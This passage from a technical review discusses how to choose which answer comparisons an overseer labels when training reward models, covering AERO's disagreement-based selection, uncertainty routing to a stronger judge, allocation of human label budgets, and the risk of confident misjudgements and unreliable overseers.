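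The method in the last row always labels a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, so it needs no overseer. It still had the highest fine-tuning score, which suggests that the gap in quality explains most of the benefit for fine-tuning. However, it produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

These results appear to conflict with the finding that moderate differences are most informative. This may be because the 30 models vary widely in quality, so it is easy to find two answers that are far apart, and the judge is unlikely to misjudge which is better. Shen and colleagues instead chose among ten answers per prompt from a single model. Whatever the reason, ActiveUltraFeedback labels one comparison for every prompt, so it does not test which prompts most need an overseer.

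### AERO

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which prompts the overseer sees. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes 20 answers to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty small reward models, built on one shared language model, each vote for the answer they score highest. Vote entropy measures how divided they are.
3. Otsu's method, a technique from image processing, splits the prompts into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. It chooses the cut-off that maximises *w*₀*w*₁(*u*₀ − *u*₁)², where *w* is each group's share of the prompts and *u* its average entropy.
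4. The overseer judges a pair of answers for each high-entropy prompt. For the others, the ensemble supplies its own verdict on the pair it is most confident about.

The language model trains on verdicts from both the overseer and the reward models. The reward models train only on the overseer's verdicts, so that they don't learn to repeat their own errors.

The comparison methods were online DPO, COPO and SEA. Online DPO compares two random answers, and COPO rewards exploration during training. Like the method being tested, SEA uses an ensemble and some of its own verdicts, but it does not choose prompts by disagreement. The table shows how often each trained model beat a fixed GPT-4 Turbo answer on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for length, with the number of overseer labels in brackets.

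| Model | AERO | SEA | COPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3% (31,500) | 14.2% (45,300) | 12.5% (64,000) | 12.9% (64,000) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.1% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% (18,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 38.9% (38,400) | 40.5% (38,400) |

AERO used 30 to 40% fewer labels than SEA and performed at least as well. Extra computation partly offsets its label savings over online DPO, since AERO generated ten times as many answers and used about 160 GPU-hours on the 1B model, compared with 67 for online DPO. On Arena-Hard, a different set of prompts, no method clearly improved on the original 8B model.

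To isolate the effect of selecting prompts by disagreement, Singhal and colleagues ran a control experiment on the 1B model in which they sent the same share of prompts to the overseer at random. The trained model won less often on average at every label budget they compared. Selecting by disagreement therefore worked better than selecting at random, at least according to the overseer, an existing reward model that also judged the wins in this experiment.

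### Filtering out ambiguous comparisons

AERO tries to exclude pairs of equally good answers by dropping any pair for which the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions exceeds 0.6 nats. This average is the part of the ensemble's total entropy that does not come from disagreement between members. A single member reaches 0.6 nats when its predicted probability is between 29% and 71%. AERO keeps pairs on which the members are individually confident but contradict each other.

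However, average entropy is also high when none of the members has learned which answer is better, so the filter may drop comparisons that a person would find easy. The filter's behaviour during training fits this concern. It dropped the most pairs when first used, after eight rounds, and only 5 to 10 per round by about round 30. True ties should not disappear as the reward models learn, although the answers also changed during training.

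Removing the filter made little difference to the results. This is a weak test of the filter, because the overseer in these experiments always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Real people are less consistent, so a filter might help more with them.

### Passing uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine which comparisons go to a stronger judge while a reward model is in use. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model that compares two answers directly and measures how far each comparison is from its training data. It handles familiar comparisons itself and passes the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. The method selects comparisons by unfamiliarity rather than by how close the predicted preference is to 50%, because a stronger judge can't resolve a true tie.

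On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending the 274 most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2%, slightly more than sending it 1,270 random ones (89.1%). DeepSeek-R1 took longer per call on uncertain comparisons, but selecting by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy in less total time.

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a language model. With about 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, the model won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge.

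### Dividing a budget of human checks

An organisation may have many tasks to check instead of one reward model to train. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human labels among tasks when the aim is to correct an AI system's estimate of an average, such as the average answer to a survey question. If the difficulty of each task were known, the best division would follow Neyman's rule, adjusted for importance and cost, with the number of labels proportional to

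√(*wA*/*c*)

where *w* is the task's importance, *c* the cost of a label and *A* the variation in human answers that the AI predictions do not explain. In their survey data, *A* ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so with equal importance and cost the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest.

Their method estimates *A* as labels arrive and favours tasks where *A* might be high. It matched the accuracy of dividing labels equally while using up to 22.7% fewer labels on synthetic data and up to 4.5% fewer on the 68-question survey. The formula also directs labels to questions people disagree on. This makes sense for measuring average opinion, but in a factual check the disagreement may just be overseer error.

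Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested uncertainty sampling on records of household tasks into which they had inserted faults, such as a moved object or a new rule. A classifier had to identify where each fault arose, what caused it and who was responsible. It reached the same accuracy with 300 labelled records chosen by uncertainty sampling as with 400 chosen at random. Zuniga and colleagues call the effect modest, and the two methods converged as labels accumulated. The labels came from the program that inserted the faults, so the measured saving assumes an overseer who never makes a mistake.

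### Confident misjudgements

A reward model can reach the same average accuracy with fewer labels even if the overseer never sees the comparisons on which the model is confidently wrong. Singhal and colleagues checked for such errors in a separate 100-round run by asking the overseer about 6,381 comparisons that the ensemble had labelled itself. The overseer agreed with the ensemble on only 76.4% of them, leaving about 1,500 mistakes among comparisons that AERO would normally never show the overseer. The full runs on the smaller models lasted 500 rounds, so agreement may improve in later rounds.

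Reward models can show false agreement just as language models can, especially when the reward models learn from the same verdicts. Suppose the overseer prefers longer answers, a known bias of AI judges. All the reward models will learn this preference, so they will not disagree about it. Asking the same overseer about more comparisons, even random ones, would only confirm it.

On RM-Bench, a harder test, Xu and colleagues used the reward model's uncertainty to choose 44% of comparisons for DeepSeek-R1 to judge, which raised overall accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9%. This average hides remaining errors on the hard subset, which tests whether style misleads a judge. Accuracy there rose from 44.9 to 65.3%, well below the 78.9% that DeepSeek-R1 achieved alone. The hard subset makes up a third of the test, so the budget could have covered all of it. Selection by uncertainty achieved 60% of the possible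 improvement on this subset, compared with 42% for random selection, but left many of the reward model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

### When the overseer is unreliable too

An overseer's labels are most useful where its accuracy most exceeds the reward model's. DeepSeek-R1 judged 78.9% of hard comparisons correctly and 94.0% of easy ones. It was still more useful on the hard comparisons, because it was 34 percentage points more accurate than the reward model on those and only 7 points more accurate on the easy ones.

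Selecting uncertain comparisons stops being worthwhile when the overseer is wrong about them too often. Suppose the reward model is 50% sure which response is better in one comparison and 90% sure in another. If the overseer is right 90% of the time on both, a verdict provides 0.53 bits of information about the uncertain comparison and 0.21 bits about the other. If the overseer is right only 60% of the time on the uncertain comparison, a verdict on it provides 0.03 bits, a seventh as much as a verdict on the other. The uncertain comparison is the better choice only if the overseer is right about it at least 76% of the time.

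Asking more overseers improves accuracy only slowly when each is often wrong. If three overseers are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 65% of the time but requires three times as many labels. If they share a bias, the improvement may disappear.

AERO's overseer, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, may have this weakness. Xu and colleagues report that it gets only 46.6% of the hard RM-Bench comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. AERO's experiments treat its verdicts as correct, so they can't show whether it tends to misjudge the selected comparisons.

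There is little direct evidence on human overseers here. When Zuniga and colleagues asked people to check the fault labels, the reviewers confirmed 98.1% of them and were uncertain about the other nine. Six of those nine involved unexpected changes in the environment, where the classifiers also had trouble locating the fault. This suggests that people and models may struggle with the same cases, but nine labels is a very small sample. The reviewers were also checking a proposed label, which is easier than finding the fault unaided.

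### Mixing uncertain and random comparisons

Reserving some labels for random comparisons has the same benefits here as a random audit sample, and it also protects against a poor uncertainty score. Suppose a tester with 300 labels uses 30 on random comparisons that the ensemble marks as settled. If 23.6% of the ensemble's verdicts are wrong, as in AERO's audit, the tester can expect to find about seven mistakes and will almost certainly find at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the tester will probably find none.

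The experimental support for mixing is indirect. AERO begins with eight rounds in which the overseer judges all 1,024 prompts, because the new reward models cannot yet give useful estimates. Melikidze and colleagues found that random pairs trained a fairly good reward model, which they interpret as a sign that variety is valuable. Cercola and colleagues tested a mixture, but they combined uncertain rivals with strong ones, not random ones. With 1,400 labels, an equal mixture reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for uncertainty alone.

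None of these experiments compares selecting uncertain cases, random cases and a mix of the two using the same number of human verdicts. Such an experiment would also need a more careful second review of some of the uncertain cases and some of the random ones. Otherwise, an overseer's mistakes on the hardest cases would count as correct labels, and the selection rule that collected the most mistakes might appear to be the best.
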